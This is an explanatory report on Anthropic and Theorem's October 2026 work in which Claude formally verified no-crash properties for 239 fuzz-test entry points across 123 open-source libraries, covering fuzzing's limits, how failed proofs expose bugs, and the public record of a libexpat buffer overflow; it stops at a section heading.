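# Long-undetected bugs found while Claude formally verified 123 open-source libraries

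## What was verified, and the ideas needed to follow it

On October 22, 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the formal verification company Theorem announced that Anthropic's language model Claude had proved that parts of 123 open-source libraries cannot crash under stated conditions. A library is code that other programs build on, for example to read an image file or unpack an archive. All 123 belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests open-source software for crashes. Claude's task was to write proofs, and it found bugs along the way because a program that crashes on some input cannot validly be proved crash-free. The Russian technology site OpenNET reported in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that there were hundreds of bugs and that earlier automated testing had missed them all.

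Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the motive for the work. AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs that fill most software, so the usual defences are no longer enough. Programmers need a way to prove code is free of bugs, and such proofs used to take experts years.

### Fuzzing, and what it misses

Fuzzing is automated testing that runs a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and checks for crashes. A fuzzer usually makes these inputs by taking a few valid examples, such as small image files, and flipping bits, deleting stretches, or splicing two files together. Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the program's code each run reaches. When an altered file reaches code that no earlier file did, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. This lets it get deeper into the program without a description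 of the file format.

Google started OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to do this around the clock for open-source projects. A library does not run by itself, so somebody has to write an entry point, a small test program that takes the fuzzer's bytes and passes them to part of the library. For a library that reads a data format, the entry point might only pass the bytes to the reading function and then free the memory holding the result. Each entry point tests only the functions it calls, and a large library may have dozens of entry points. Anthropic also uses OSS-Fuzz projects to measure how well its models find and exploit flaws, working with a set of roughly 1,000 repositories and 7,000 entry points. The 123 libraries are equal to about an eighth of the repositories in number, and the 239 entry points that Claude verified are equal to about a thirtieth of the entry points.

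Memory-safety errors, the bugs that matter most for security, do not reliably crash a program. They occur when a program reads or writes memory that it may not use or has already released. A C program that reads one byte past the end of a buffer (a block of memory set aside for some data) often gets a byte that belongs to something else and continues with a wrong value. OSS-Fuzz therefore builds programs with AddressSanitizer, a memory-error detector that comes with the compiler, the tool that translates source code into processor instructions. AddressSanitizer puts forbidden zones around each buffer, records which bytes the program may access, and adds a check before each access. If the program tries to access a forbidden byte, it stops immediately with an error report, so a fuzzer can detect errors that would otherwise be silent.

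But AddressSanitizer only checks accesses that happen during a run, so it can catch a bug only if the fuzzer tries an input that triggers it. OSS-Fuzz has run trillions of tests (a trillion is 10^12), but there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, different inputs of just 16 bytes. The fuzzer's record of which code it has reached makes up for much of this difference, since most inputs send a program down the same few paths. The record helps least when a path opens only under rare conditions. If a program enters a branch only when four bytes of the file have one exact value, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. Fuzzers have techniques for a simple comparison like that, but fewer for a bug that needs several unusual conditions together. A fuzzer can also reach a line of code without the values that make it fail, and after that it gets little or no signal about which inputs come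 closer to the bug.

Input size also limits fuzzing, because large inputs slow testing down and testers usually keep them to about 1 MB. However long a fuzzer runs at that limit, it can't find a bug that appears only in a bigger file, such as a counter that overflows after many millions of items.

### Formal verification, specifications and Rocq

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers. A specification is a precise statement of what the program must or must not do.

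A proof can cover inputs that nobody tries. Suppose a function reads a name from a file, rejects it if it is longer than 32 bytes, and otherwise copies it into a 32-byte buffer. A fuzzer would try names of many lengths, but a proof needs only two cases. If the name is longer than 32 bytes, the function writes nothing. If it is 32 bytes or shorter, the whole name fits in the buffer. These cases cover every possible name. Real programs are much harder to verify, largely because of loops. Proving something about a loop requires a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass keeps true. Finding that statement usually means working out why the code is correct.

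Some specifications only rule out crashes, which leaves open whether the program gives right answers. The October work also included a few proofs of stricter specifications. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for it. Claude also wrote an interpreter for a subset of the Python programming language and proved that it follows the rules of CPython, the standard Python implementation. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both the interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases. This test was useful because a proof can only relate the interpreter to a written description of Python, and that description might not match how CPython behaves.

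Claude wrote its proofs for the 123 libraries in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. In a proof assistant, both the statement and its proof are code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof against fixed rules of logic. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic expressed the expected outcome of each existing fuzz test as a property of the compiled program, Claude generated the proof code, and Rocq's kernel checked that code against the property.

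It is reasonable to accept a proof from a language model only because the kernel checks it. Models make mistakes and present them with confidence, but the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that this hardly matters for proofs, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. A sceptical reader can ignore how Claude arrived at a proof, but still has to trust the kernel, the specification, and the mathematical model of the computer on which the program is supposed to run. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that a checked proof holds only relative to its model and specification, and that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to getting those two right.

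### Why such proofs were rare

The usual example of how much work formal verification takes is seL4, a microkernel (the core of an operating system cut down to as little code as possible). Its developers verified it in 2009 with Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant. Writing the code took about 2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

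CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved it correct in Rocq, took less work but was still a research project. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, and Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports eight lines of proof for every line of the compiler. Specialists wrote both systems intending from the start to prove them correct, whereas the OSS-Fuzz libraries are mostly ordinary code whose developers never expected anyone to prove anything about it.

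Language models had begun to change this before October 2026, though with a lot of human help. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* noted that even experts find this kind of proof slow and error-prone, and reported with some surprise that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps unaided. It still needed a person to act as its project manager. Yao's MIT thesis of May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, said that verified code was still too expensive for most production software. Anthropic said that the work on the 123 libraries took a few weeks.

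### The no-crash property and its conditions

For each of the 239 entry points, Claude proved that on any input under 64 MB, the program ends without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a check that programmers write into their code to stop the program if something they assumed was always true turns out to be false. As worded, the property also rules out endless loops, since the program has to end. The size limit is about 64 times the input size that fuzzers usually try.

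EconoTimes lists the conditions under which the guarantee holds, and each leaves something out.

- The proof is about one entry point and the library code it reaches. Functions that no verified entry point calls remain unproved.
- The program is machine code for RISC-V, an open processor instruction set. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors and most phones use Arm, and a compiler turns the same source code into different instructions for each.
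- The program has a single thread, so it does one thing at a time. Bugs that arise when two threads change the same data at once fall outside the proof.
- The program is statically linked: all the code it needs, including the standard C library, sits in one file. Ordinary Linux programs usually load shared libraries when they start.
- The program has a fixed amount of memory and runs on a modelled Linux, a mathematical description of how the operating system responds when the program asks it for something. A real system can depart from the description, and so can a faulty chip.

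The figure of 239 includes only successes. Anthropic is also releasing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, and it is publishing proofs only for targets that needed no code changes. So some of the verified programs contain Claude's repairs. For those programs, the guarantee applies to the repaired version, and the copy on a user's machine may still have the bug.

Logic bugs are another class of bug that the no-crash property does not cover. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes them as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a piece of software should work. A program that accepts a wrong password, for example, still runs to the end, touches only its own memory and fails no assertion. Logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, so proving that those failures never occur does not rule out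 logic bugs. Claude's proofs are far more thorough than fuzzing, but they cover the same kinds of failure.

### The size of the proofs

Claude's proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), an average of roughly 750,000 lines per entry point. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or around 33 lines per instruction.

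At that length, the proof for a single program is about three times as long as the 200,000-line proof of seL4, but it establishes much less. The seL4 proof showed that the kernel does what its specification requires, while Claude's showed only that the program doesn't crash. The extra length comes at least partly from working with machine code, where one line of C becomes many small steps and the proof has to account for each. It probably also matters that no person has to read the proof. A human team has good reason to keep a proof short because its members must write and maintain it by hand. When a model writes the proof and a proof checker verifies it, a longer proof mainly takes more computing time.

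### Why machine code

Processors run compiled code, and compilers have bugs, so a proof about C source holds for the running program only if the compiler translated it correctly. Malte Leip of the security firm Zellic, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026), gives this as one reason for verifying compiled programs. Another is that full coverage takes a smaller mathematical model, which leaves less to trust. The approach also works for programs from many compilers and languages. For OpenNET, the main advantage is that nobody has to rewrite existing software in a language designed for verification.

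A proof at a higher level can also fail to cover the code underneath. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a version of zlib verified in Lean, another proof assistant, revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code the verified program ran on. A statically linked program contains such supporting code in the same file, so a proof about the whole file has to account for it.

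RISC-V is a compromise because its instruction set is notably easier to model than x86, as Leip acknowledges, but x86 is much more common. On October 30, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Zellic and its partner V12 published what they believe is the first machine-checked proof covering a complete run of a statically linked 64-bit x86 program on Linux.

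## How a failed proof attempt reveals a bug

### From a fuzz test to proof obligations

Each of Claude's proofs started from an existing OSS-Fuzz entry point. The theorem is an exact statement of the fuzz test's implicit claim that no input will crash the program. According to OpenNET, the fuzz tests were converted into formal specifications automatically. This step suits automation because only the program changes from one theorem to the next.

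The prover splits a statement like that into smaller statements called proof obligations, such as "this write stays inside its buffer" or "this loop ends". Rocq accepts the theorem only when every obligation has a proof. The prover can also add helper lemmas, which are small general facts that are proved once and reused.

Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) give a small real example in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*. They translated a function from Plonky3, a toolkit for cryptographic proofs, into Lean and asked an AI prover called Aleph to prove two theorems about it. The first was that the function's result never exceeds a maximum set by the caller. The function ends by choosing the smaller of two numbers, so Aleph proved a helper lemma that the smaller of a and b is never more than b. It then worked through the function step by step until only that choice was left,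 and applied the lemma.

The second theorem was that the result never exceeds the difference between two heights. This was harder to prove because the subtraction fails if the second height is larger than the first, so Aleph had to use the theorem's assumption that the second height is smaller.

A theorem about a fuzz test assumes nothing about the contents of the input, which can be any bytes. If the proof needs one number to be smaller than another at a subtraction, that fact has to follow from something the program does, usually an earlier check. If the programmer forgot the check, the proof gets stuck at the subtraction.

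### A counter that goes below zero

In a textbook example, a program has a table with ten slots, numbered 0 to 9, and a counter that holds the number of the current slot. The counter is an unsigned 8-bit number, so it can hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255. The program reads an amount from its input, subtracts it from the counter, and writes to the slot whose number is now in the counter.

Suppose the counter holds 3 and the amount is 5. The counter cannot store the true answer, −2, so it wraps around to 3 − 5 + 256 = 254. The program then writes to slot 254 of a ten-slot table, overwriting memory that belongs to something else.

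The proof obligation at this write is "the index is below 10". Call the old counter value i and the amount s. The prover knows that i is below 10 and that s is between 0 and 255. There are two cases:

- If s is at most i, the new index is i − s. This is no larger than i, so it is below 10.
- If s is larger than i, the new index is i − s + 256. The prover would have to show that this is below 10, and for i = 3 and s = 5 it is 254.

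The second case has no proof because the statement is false. With the counter at 3, the 256 possible amounts have these effects:

| Amount subtracted | New index | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 3 down to 0 | Writes to the intended slot |
| 4 to 249 | 255 down to 10 | Writes outside the table |
| 250 to 255 | 9 down to 4 | Writes to a wrong slot inside the table |

If the program checks s before the subtraction and rejects the input when s is larger than i, the second case can no longer reach the write. The first case already has a proof, so the obligation is now provable.

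The example also shows why the mathematical model has to copy the machine's arithmetic. With ordinary integers, 3 − 5 is −2, which is below 10, so a prover could prove "the index is below 10" for the faulty program. Andrews and Zhang (2026) faced this problem in *Formalizing CPython* when they used Claude Opus 5.5 to copy functions from CPython's C code into Lean. Their copy of the function that computes the length of a range uses addition and subtraction that wrap around at 2^64, as the C code does.

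### Two reasons for a failed proof

When Claude fails to prove a proof obligation, either the statement is false or Claude has not found the argument. Rocq rejects the attempted proof in both cases, but only a false statement can point to a bug, and many true statements are hard to prove.

Dafny, for example, is a programming language whose verifier tries to find proofs automatically. According to its developers, when the verifier gets stuck, programmers still often have to add hints, such as a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. Feng (2026) notes in *From Sorry to QED* that a missing side condition or misapplied lemma can also make a Lean proof fail even when its outline is sound.

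Klaus and colleagues found that their AI provers did well on case splits and simple inequalities. The provers failed to prove some true statements, including one that two definitions of the same polynomial operation agree, where a person had to choose the right lemmas. They also did not find the invariants needed for loops. This evidence is thin, since it comes from two completed theorems and some informal experiments in early 2026, and it probably understates what Claude could do by October. Code that reads files is full of loops, so Claude must have found many loop invariants to finish 239 proofs.

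Even a false obligation does not always mean a bug. Suppose earlier code in the counter program ensures that s is at most i, but Claude's description of that code leaves this out. The values i = 3 and s = 5 then disprove the obligation as Claude wrote it, although no input could produce them. The program is fine, but Claude needs to describe it more fully.

The theorem covers every input, so a single input that crashes the program shows that the theorem is false. Running the actual program on that input also rules out a mistake in the mathematical model. If nobody has found a failing input, one may still exist, so the specifications that Anthropic is releasing for targets Claude could not prove are open questions. Without a failing input, the lack of a proof is not evidence that those libraries have a bug or that they are safe.

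Some bugs probably came to light without a failed proof obligation. OpenNET lists logic errors among the flaws that Claude found, and the no-crash property does not cover those. Claude may have noticed them while working out what the code does, or while proving one of the stricter specifications. According to Tolmach and Klaus, turning code into formal statements forces a person or a model to reason explicitly about the code's behaviour and assumptions. A proof also has to cover odd cases that a manual barely mentions, such as a number one larger than the maximum the C code can handle, and Andrews and Zhang found that bugs occur in such cases.

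### The repair and what the theorem then covers

If a bug makes a proof obligation false, the proof can continue only if the program changes. OpenNET reports that Claude prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs while building the proofs. A fix changes the source code, which the compiler then turns into new machine code. The finished theorem is about this new machine code and is false for the original program.

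A proof that the patched program doesn't crash doesn't show that the patch is good. In the example with the counter, a programmer could put the check after the subtraction instead, and reject the input if the new index is 10 or more. The obligation would then be provable, but with the counter at 3, amounts from 250 to 255 would still pass the check, and the program would write to the wrong slot. An even worse patch would reject every input, and it would also be provable because a program that does nothing never crashes. Somebody who knows the library still has to judge whether the patched version does its job.

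### Why random testing can miss the same bug

The counter bug is easy to find by fuzzing. With the counter at 3, 246 of the 256 possible amounts cause a write outside the table, so a fuzzer that reaches the subtraction will trigger the bug almost at once. Suppose the program subtracts only when four bytes of the input have one exact value. A blind guess matches that value about once in 4.3 billion (2^32) tries, and there is a 37% chance that none of that many guesses will match.

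In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) tested a small program with AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, which ran 98.2 million inputs in 12 hours, or about 2,300 a second. At that speed, 4.3 billion tries take about 22 days. If the program required two exact 4-byte values at once, blind guessing would take around 260 million years.

Coverage-guided fuzzers can do far better because they keep any input that reaches new code. Suppose the program compares the four bytes one at a time. An input with the first byte right gets one comparison further than the others, so the fuzzer keeps it and alters it until the second byte is right too. In a 1,000-byte file, a random change to a single byte has a 1 in 256,000 chance of putting the right value in the right place. The fuzzer needs four such successes, or about a million tries, which takes seven or eight minutes at AFL++'s speed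 in that test.

Often, though, a program compares all four bytes in a single instruction, so an input with three correct bytes gets no further than one with none. Some fuzzers solve this by having the compiler split the comparison into smaller ones. Others record the value the program compares the bytes against and copy it into the next input. Copying works less well when the program transforms the bytes before comparing them, because that value then never appears in the file.

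A fuzzer that gets past the comparison still has to find an amount that makes the subtraction go wrong. Coverage doesn't help with that, because the same instruction runs whether or not the result is wrong. This hardly matters when most amounts cause an error. But if the amount were a 32-bit number and only one value caused an error, each guess would again have one chance in 4.3 billion of finding it.

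A proof must cover both outcomes of the comparison, however unlikely one of them is. In the branch with the subtraction, the obligation is still "the index is below 10". This branch also fixes the value of four bytes of the input, but that doesn't limit the amount, so the obligation remains false.

### What an agent can see when a Rocq proof fails

When a proof in Rocq gets stuck, Rocq displays the proof state, which lists the facts available at that point and the statements that still need a proof. In the counter example, the list of facts would include "i is below 10", and the remaining statement would be that the new index is below 10. The list would not include "s is at most i". An AI agent can read this display and look for the missing fact in the program.

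Fang and Xiong studied how much this helps. They asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 to write an interpreter for the 47 instructions of the basic 32-bit version of RISC-V, and to prove properties of its core in Rocq. One property was that an instruction changes only the parts of the machine it should. Whenever Rocq rejected something, the agent received the error message, the proof state and the relevant code. It then revised either the proof or the program and tried again. The agent produced 1,859 lines of verified Rocq within 30 minutes and without human help, and a conversion tool turned them into 2,848 lines of C++. The interpreter passed all 265 tests, and 12 hours of fuzzing found no crashes or hangs.

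Fang and Xiong then gave the agent the same task and the same 30 minutes with Dafny instead of Rocq, and it did not finish. Dafny passes each proof obligation to an automatic solver, which kept timing out in the failed run. A timeout shows that a proof failed but gives little information about why, and Fang and Xiong think this explains the difference. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one task with one reported run for each tool, and they do not claim that Rocq is better in general. Their agent also had an easier job than Claude had with the OSS-Fuzz libraries, because it could write the program in whatever way made the proofs simplest, while Claude had to work with the machine code of existing C programs.

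Theorem, Anthropic's partner in the October work, had reached a similar view in an earlier project, in which AI translated 1,276 pieces of formal code and proved the translations correct. Theorem's *lf-lean* attributes the result partly to rich feedback from the proof assistant, which let the AI keep improving its attempts without human guidance. The company estimates that the verification alone would have taken people 2.5 person-years.

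Other researchers have tried to get more information from failed proofs. Feng's system, MathEye, works on mathematical proofs that language models write in Lean. When part of a proof fails, MathEye puts a placeholder there and keeps checking, so an early mistake does not hide the state of everything after it. The placeholders mark exactly which obligations the model could not prove. Many of these depend on one another, so MathEye finds a smallest set that would complete the whole proof and presents it to a mathematician as questions in ordinary mathematical language. It completed 28 of 30 test problems this way and needed 55% fewer interactions with the mathematician.

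## What Anthropic and Theorem have said about the bugs

### How many bugs, and of what kind

Anthropic says the bugs Claude found during the proof work "had eluded detection for years". News reports put the number in the hundreds, but neither OpenNET nor a Russian-language article on a Ukrainian news site, *Claude обнаружил сотни скрытых уязвимостей в ПО* ("Claude discovered hundreds of hidden vulnerabilities in software", 2026), gives an exact figure.

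The article calls the bugs vulnerabilities in its title but mostly errors or defects in its text. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use, and some violations of the no-crash property are fairly harmless. A failed assertion violates it, for example, although the assertion may be there to stop the program before anything worse happens. The resulting crash is a nuisance on a laptop, but it can put a server that accepts files from strangers out of action. A write outside a buffer is usually more dangerous because it can change data that determines what the program does next.

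OpenNET mentions both buffer overflows and logic errors. The Ukrainian article gives five examples:

| What the code does | What is known about the bug | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Decompresses data | A counter underflow can cause writes outside a buffer | Not named |
| Decodes images | Finding it took about 64 MB of data and over 2 GB of memory | Not named |
| Works with open files | A read outside the permitted memory depends on the order of operations | Not named |
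| Reads XML, a text format for structured data | A buffer overflow, listed as CVE-2026-56132 | libexpat |
| Limits file transfers | A logic error lets a user get around the limit | Not named |

Libexpat is the only library that either account names as having a bug.

### The decompressor

In this decompressor, which turns a compressed file back into the original data, a counter could go below zero, and the program could then write outside the memory it was supposed to use. The counter in the textbook example goes wrong in the same way, but a fuzzer that reached the subtraction there would trigger the bug almost at once. The decompressor fails only on a rare input of about 20 MB, 20 times the usual limit for fuzzing.

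Raising the limit would make the bug reachable in principle, but each test would take much longer. Fang and Xiong's experiment ran 2,300 inputs a second, and a fuzzer would have to process 46 GB a second to match that rate with 20 MB inputs. Random changes also become less useful as files grow. In a 20 MB file, a random change to one byte has about a 1 in 5 billion chance of setting a particular byte to a particular value. Even at 2,300 inputs a second, that would take 26 days on average.

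Input size affects a proof much less, because the argument about a single pass of a loop is the same whether the loop runs ten times or ten million times. The proof fails at the faulty subtraction however much input it takes to trigger the bug.

The proofs have an input size limit too, which can hide similar bugs. Suppose a 32-bit counter goes up by one for every byte the program reads. On an input under 64 MB, the counter stays far below its maximum of about 4.3 billion, so a prover can easily show that it cannot overflow. On a 5 GB file, the counter would wrap around to zero, but the no-crash theorem would still be true because it does not cover a file that large.

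It is unclear how useful the decompressor bug would be to an attacker. The file's size would not be much of an obstacle, since people often download 20 MB files. The bug's usefulness depends more on whether the attacker can choose what the program writes and where, which neither account specifies.

### Other bugs that fuzzers were unlikely to find

The image decoder bug is an even more extreme case of the same problem. It takes an input of about 64 MB to trigger, which is at the very edge of what the proofs cover. Memory use is another obstacle, because fuzzers usually stop a run that uses too much. LibFuzzer, one of the fuzzers that OSS-Fuzz uses, has a default limit of 2 GB, so at that setting it would stop and report excessive memory use before it reached the bug.

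The bug in the file-handling code depends on file descriptors, the numbers Linux gives a program to refer to its open files. The program reads outside its permitted memory only after a certain sequence of operations on these descriptors. Code coverage may do little to help a fuzzer find that sequence. If each operation has already run in some other order, running them in the dangerous order may not reach any new code, so coverage would not lead the fuzzer to keep an input that comes close.

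The file transfer bug is different because it doesn't have to cause a crash. It lets somebody get around a limit on uploads or downloads (the Russian word can mean either). As with other logic bugs, both fuzzing and a proof of the no-crash property can miss it. In separate work published on December 2, 2026, Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to look for logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

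### A difficult proof in cpp-httplib

Some of the hardest proofs concerned correct code. One was for cpp-httplib, a C++ library for writing web servers and clients. To show that the program could not run out of stack space, Claude had to prove a limit on the height of a tree structure in the C++ standard library.

The stack is the memory that holds data for unfinished function calls. Each call uses some stack space until it returns. If a function calls itself too many times before returning, the stack runs out of space and the program crashes.

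The C++ standard library usually keeps sorted collections in a tree, where each entry has at most two others directly below it. The function that deletes the tree typically calls itself on the entries below the current one. The number of unfinished calls can reach the tree's height, which is the number of entries on the longest path from top to bottom.

If every byte of the input could add one entry, an input under 64 MB would add fewer than 2^26 entries, or about 67 million. If each entry were a child of the previous one, deleting the tree could require about 67 million nested calls. RISC-V programs normally allocate stack space in multiples of 16 bytes, so these calls would need at least 1 GB of stack, while Linux usually gives a program 8 MB.

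The usual implementation avoids this with a red-black tree, which rearranges itself as entries come and go. It marks each entry red or black and keeps two rules:

- A red entry never has another red entry directly below it.
- Every path from the top down to an empty place passes the same number of black entries.

If that number is b, every path has at least b entries, so the top b levels of the tree are full and contain 2^b − 1 entries. A tree with n entries therefore has b ≤ log₂(n + 1). Two red entries never follow each other, so at most about half the entries on a path are red, and no path is longer than 2b. The height is therefore at most 2 log₂(n + 1). With fewer than 2^26 entries, this means at most 52 small function calls, which fit easily on the stack.

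Textbook proofs of the tree's height limit take a few lines. A proof about a compiled program also has to show that the machine code keeps both rules whenever it changes the tree. A fuzz test needs no such proof because it only runs the program and checks whether the stack overflows. Neither OpenNET nor the Ukrainian article reports a bug in cpp-httplib, and the height limit is true. If Claude's early attempts to prove the limit failed, it was because the argument was hard to find.

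### Findings outside the 123 libraries

Verification work has also turned up errors in the documentation of x86 processors and a few hardware bugs. These are separate from the bugs in the 123 libraries, whose proofs are about RISC-V programs. They matter because a proof about machine code depends on its model of the processor, and a model built from a faulty manual contains the same mistakes. Running the same instructions on the model and on a real processor can reveal a mismatch, which someone must then trace to the manual or the chip.

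There is also no good reason to attribute a reported surge of vulnerabilities in a PDF reader to the proof work, since OpenNET and the Ukrainian article do not mention a PDF reader and Claude has found many bugs without writing proofs. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. They gave the model a virtual machine with ordinary debugging and fuzzing tools but no special instructions for using them.

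One of those vulnerabilities was in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files. Claude tried fuzzing it and then reading the code, but found nothing significant. It then read the project's change history and found an earlier security fix. It checked where else the program called the same function and found a place that still lacked the fix. A rise in reported bugs in PDF software could easily come from this kind of work.

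### How long the bugs went undetected

Anthropic's statement that the bugs went undetected for years is plausible, but the ages of individual bugs would be better evidence. A project's history of changes normally records when somebody wrote the faulty code, but neither OpenNET nor the Ukrainian article gives those dates. The length of time that OSS-Fuzz has tested a library is only a rough guide to a bug's age, because a library tested for eight years can contain a bug that a programmer added last spring. OSS-Fuzz began in 2016, so it cannot have missed any bug for more than about ten years.

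Some old bugs survive heavy fuzzing. Carlini and colleagues looked at projects that fuzzers had tested for millions of hours of processor time, and found bugs that had gone undetected for decades.

Two of their examples help explain how this happens. OpenSC, a smart card tool, had a buffer overflow in code that fuzzers rarely reached because many conditions had to hold first. CGIF, a GIF library, relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original, which is nearly always true. According to Carlini and colleagues, a fuzzer could have run every line and taken every branch of CGIF without finding the bug, because triggering it requires a very specific sequence of operations. These examples make Anthropic's statement easier to believe. They also show that a model can find such bugs by reading code, so a bug's long survival does not mean that finding it required a proof.

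Some of the bugs may also depend on the type of processor. OSS-Fuzz mainly tests programs compiled for x86, while Claude's proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V. In C, for example, the char type can normally hold negative numbers on x86 but not on RISC-V, so the same source code can fail on one and work on the other. Fuzzing on x86 would never find a bug that exists only on RISC-V, and few people would run into one. Processor differences probably don't explain most of the known examples, since large inputs and unusual sequences of operations are hard to test on any processor.

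### Severity and the missing details

The five examples are too few to represent the hundreds of bugs. Reporters tend to pick the most striking cases, so the rest may be less serious. Neither OpenNET nor the Ukrainian article gives a full list of the bugs, a count for each kind, or severity ratings. Both also omit how many of the bugs an attacker could exploit and how many were found because a proof failed.

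Some details may be missing because maintainers need time to fix the bugs. The ledger on Anthropic's public dashboard for the vulnerabilities it reports shows 7,349 entries, the latest dated November 1, 2026. Before Anthropic notifies a maintainer, an entry shows only a date and a hash, a short code computed from a record. Once Anthropic publishes the record, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the record has not changed.

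After Anthropic reports a bug to the maintainer, the entry also shows the discovery date, severity assessments and the status of the report. It shows the project's name and the kind of bug only when the disclosure window closes. Carlini and colleagues describe 90 days as the industry standard. For a bug reported on the day of the October announcement, a 90-day window would close on January 20, 2027.

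The ledger may include bugs from the proof work, but these details do not show how Claude found any given bug. The total of 7,349 therefore cannot be used as the missing bug count for the 123 libraries, and the ledger's severity assessments cannot show how serious those bugs were.

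## The public record of one bug: a buffer overflow in libexpat

Of the five bugs that news reports describe, only CVE-2026-56132 in libexpat has a public history. Libexpat is a library that reads XML. In *Expat 2.8.2 released, fixes 13 vulnerabilities*, its maintainer, Sebastian Pipping, calls it one of the most widely used free XML parsers written in C. It is a streaming parser, which means it passes each piece of a document to the program as soon as it has read it, so the whole document never has to be in memory. James Clark, the technical lead of the group that produced the XML standard, created libexpat. Mozilla, Perl and Python all use it to read XML, according to a copy of its manual kept by the operating system project NetBSD. A flaw in libexpat can therefore affect many programs.

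### Two parsers and one array

Libexpat sometimes uses a second parser for part of a document. The two parsers share some data, including an array called the scaffolding index, which libexpat fills in while it reads the rules for what a document may contain. Each parser also has a private array. Before the fix, each parser used a single number as the size of both arrays.

That number could become wrong because one parser could resize the shared array without updating the other parser's number. According to the developers' repair notes in AlmaLinux's *Fix CVE-2026-56132*, the code for enlarging the array could shrink it. Suppose one parser has recorded the size as eight and the other resizes the array to four. The first parser can then write to the sixth place, because six is within its recorded limit, and overwrite memory that belongs to something else.

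A proof covering this code could not be completed at the write, because the program checks the position against the parser's own number, which can be larger than the shared array's real size. As with the textbook counter, code coverage would do little to help a fuzzer find the error.

*ANT-2026-X3EB6DN3 · libexpat/libexpat*, Anthropic's record of the bug, describes a real buffer overflow but places the bad write in the wrong array. It names the private array, whose entries are one byte each. But the crash log in the same record shows a write of four bytes, the size of an entry in the shared array, and the developers fixed the shared array.

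### Who found it, and how

Anthropic credits the discovery to its model Claude Mythos Preview and logged the bug on March 20, 2026. The security firm Trail of Bits checked the finding and reported it to libexpat on May 28. Pipping credits Anthropic, Alessandro Gario of Trail of Bits and the developer Matthew Fernandez with reporting and fixing it.

It is less clear whether the proof work contributed to the discovery. OpenNET gives the bug as an example of what Claude found while building proofs, and may have taken this from Anthropic's report, which it links to. For the bug itself, OpenNET links to Debian's page, which mentions neither Claude nor proofs, and Anthropic's record of the bug doesn't mention proofs either. The crash log comes from one of libexpat's own fuzz tests, run on a single prepared input with AddressSanitizer enabled. An existing fuzz test could therefore reach the bug,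 although fuzzing had not exposed it. Anthropic also lists the bug on its public dashboard, among the results of a general programme that uses Claude to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software.

The dates also make it less certain that Claude found this bug during the verification. Anthropic logged the bug seven months before it announced the proofs, and it said the work on the 123 libraries took a few weeks. If those weeks were in the summer or autumn, Claude had already found the bug in some other way.

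OpenNET could still be right. The proof work may have started by March, or a proof attempt may have rediscovered a bug that Anthropic already knew about. The developers' notes cite three Anthropic finding numbers for this flaw, so Claude seems to have found it more than once. But the public evidence does not show that any of these findings came from a proof. The bug is a good example of what a proof can expose, but only weak evidence that a proof was needed to find it.

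### How long the bug was there

The developers did not record when the faulty code entered libexpat, either in the change log or in their notes on the fix. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-56132 (GCVE-0-2026-56132)* (2026), a copy of the CVE record kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists every version before 2.8.2 as affected. OSV's *CVE-2026-56132* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, even names releases from 1998. Both entries start their range at version 0, as one would if nobody had looked up the real starting point, so the list probably doesn't mean that anyone tested those early releases.

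Version 2.5.0, which libexpat's change log dates to October 25, 2022, gives a firmer minimum age for the bug. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, later adapted the fix to that version. Its patch removes the faulty lines, so version 2.5.0 must have contained them. The bug was therefore at least three years and almost five months old when Anthropic logged it, which fits the company's statement that the bugs had gone undetected for years.

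In 2022 the developers fixed two other bugs close to this one. In January, *Merge pull request #538 from libexpat/issue-532-integer-overflow* (Pipping, 2022) added protection against the same size number, in the same function, growing too large for its variable. Version 2.5.0 then fixed a bug in which libexpat destroyed shared data too early while creating a second parser. CVE-2026-56132 appears only when the size number and the sharing between parsers are considered together, and each fix dealt with only one of them.

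### Why a medium rating can go with "arbitrary code execution"

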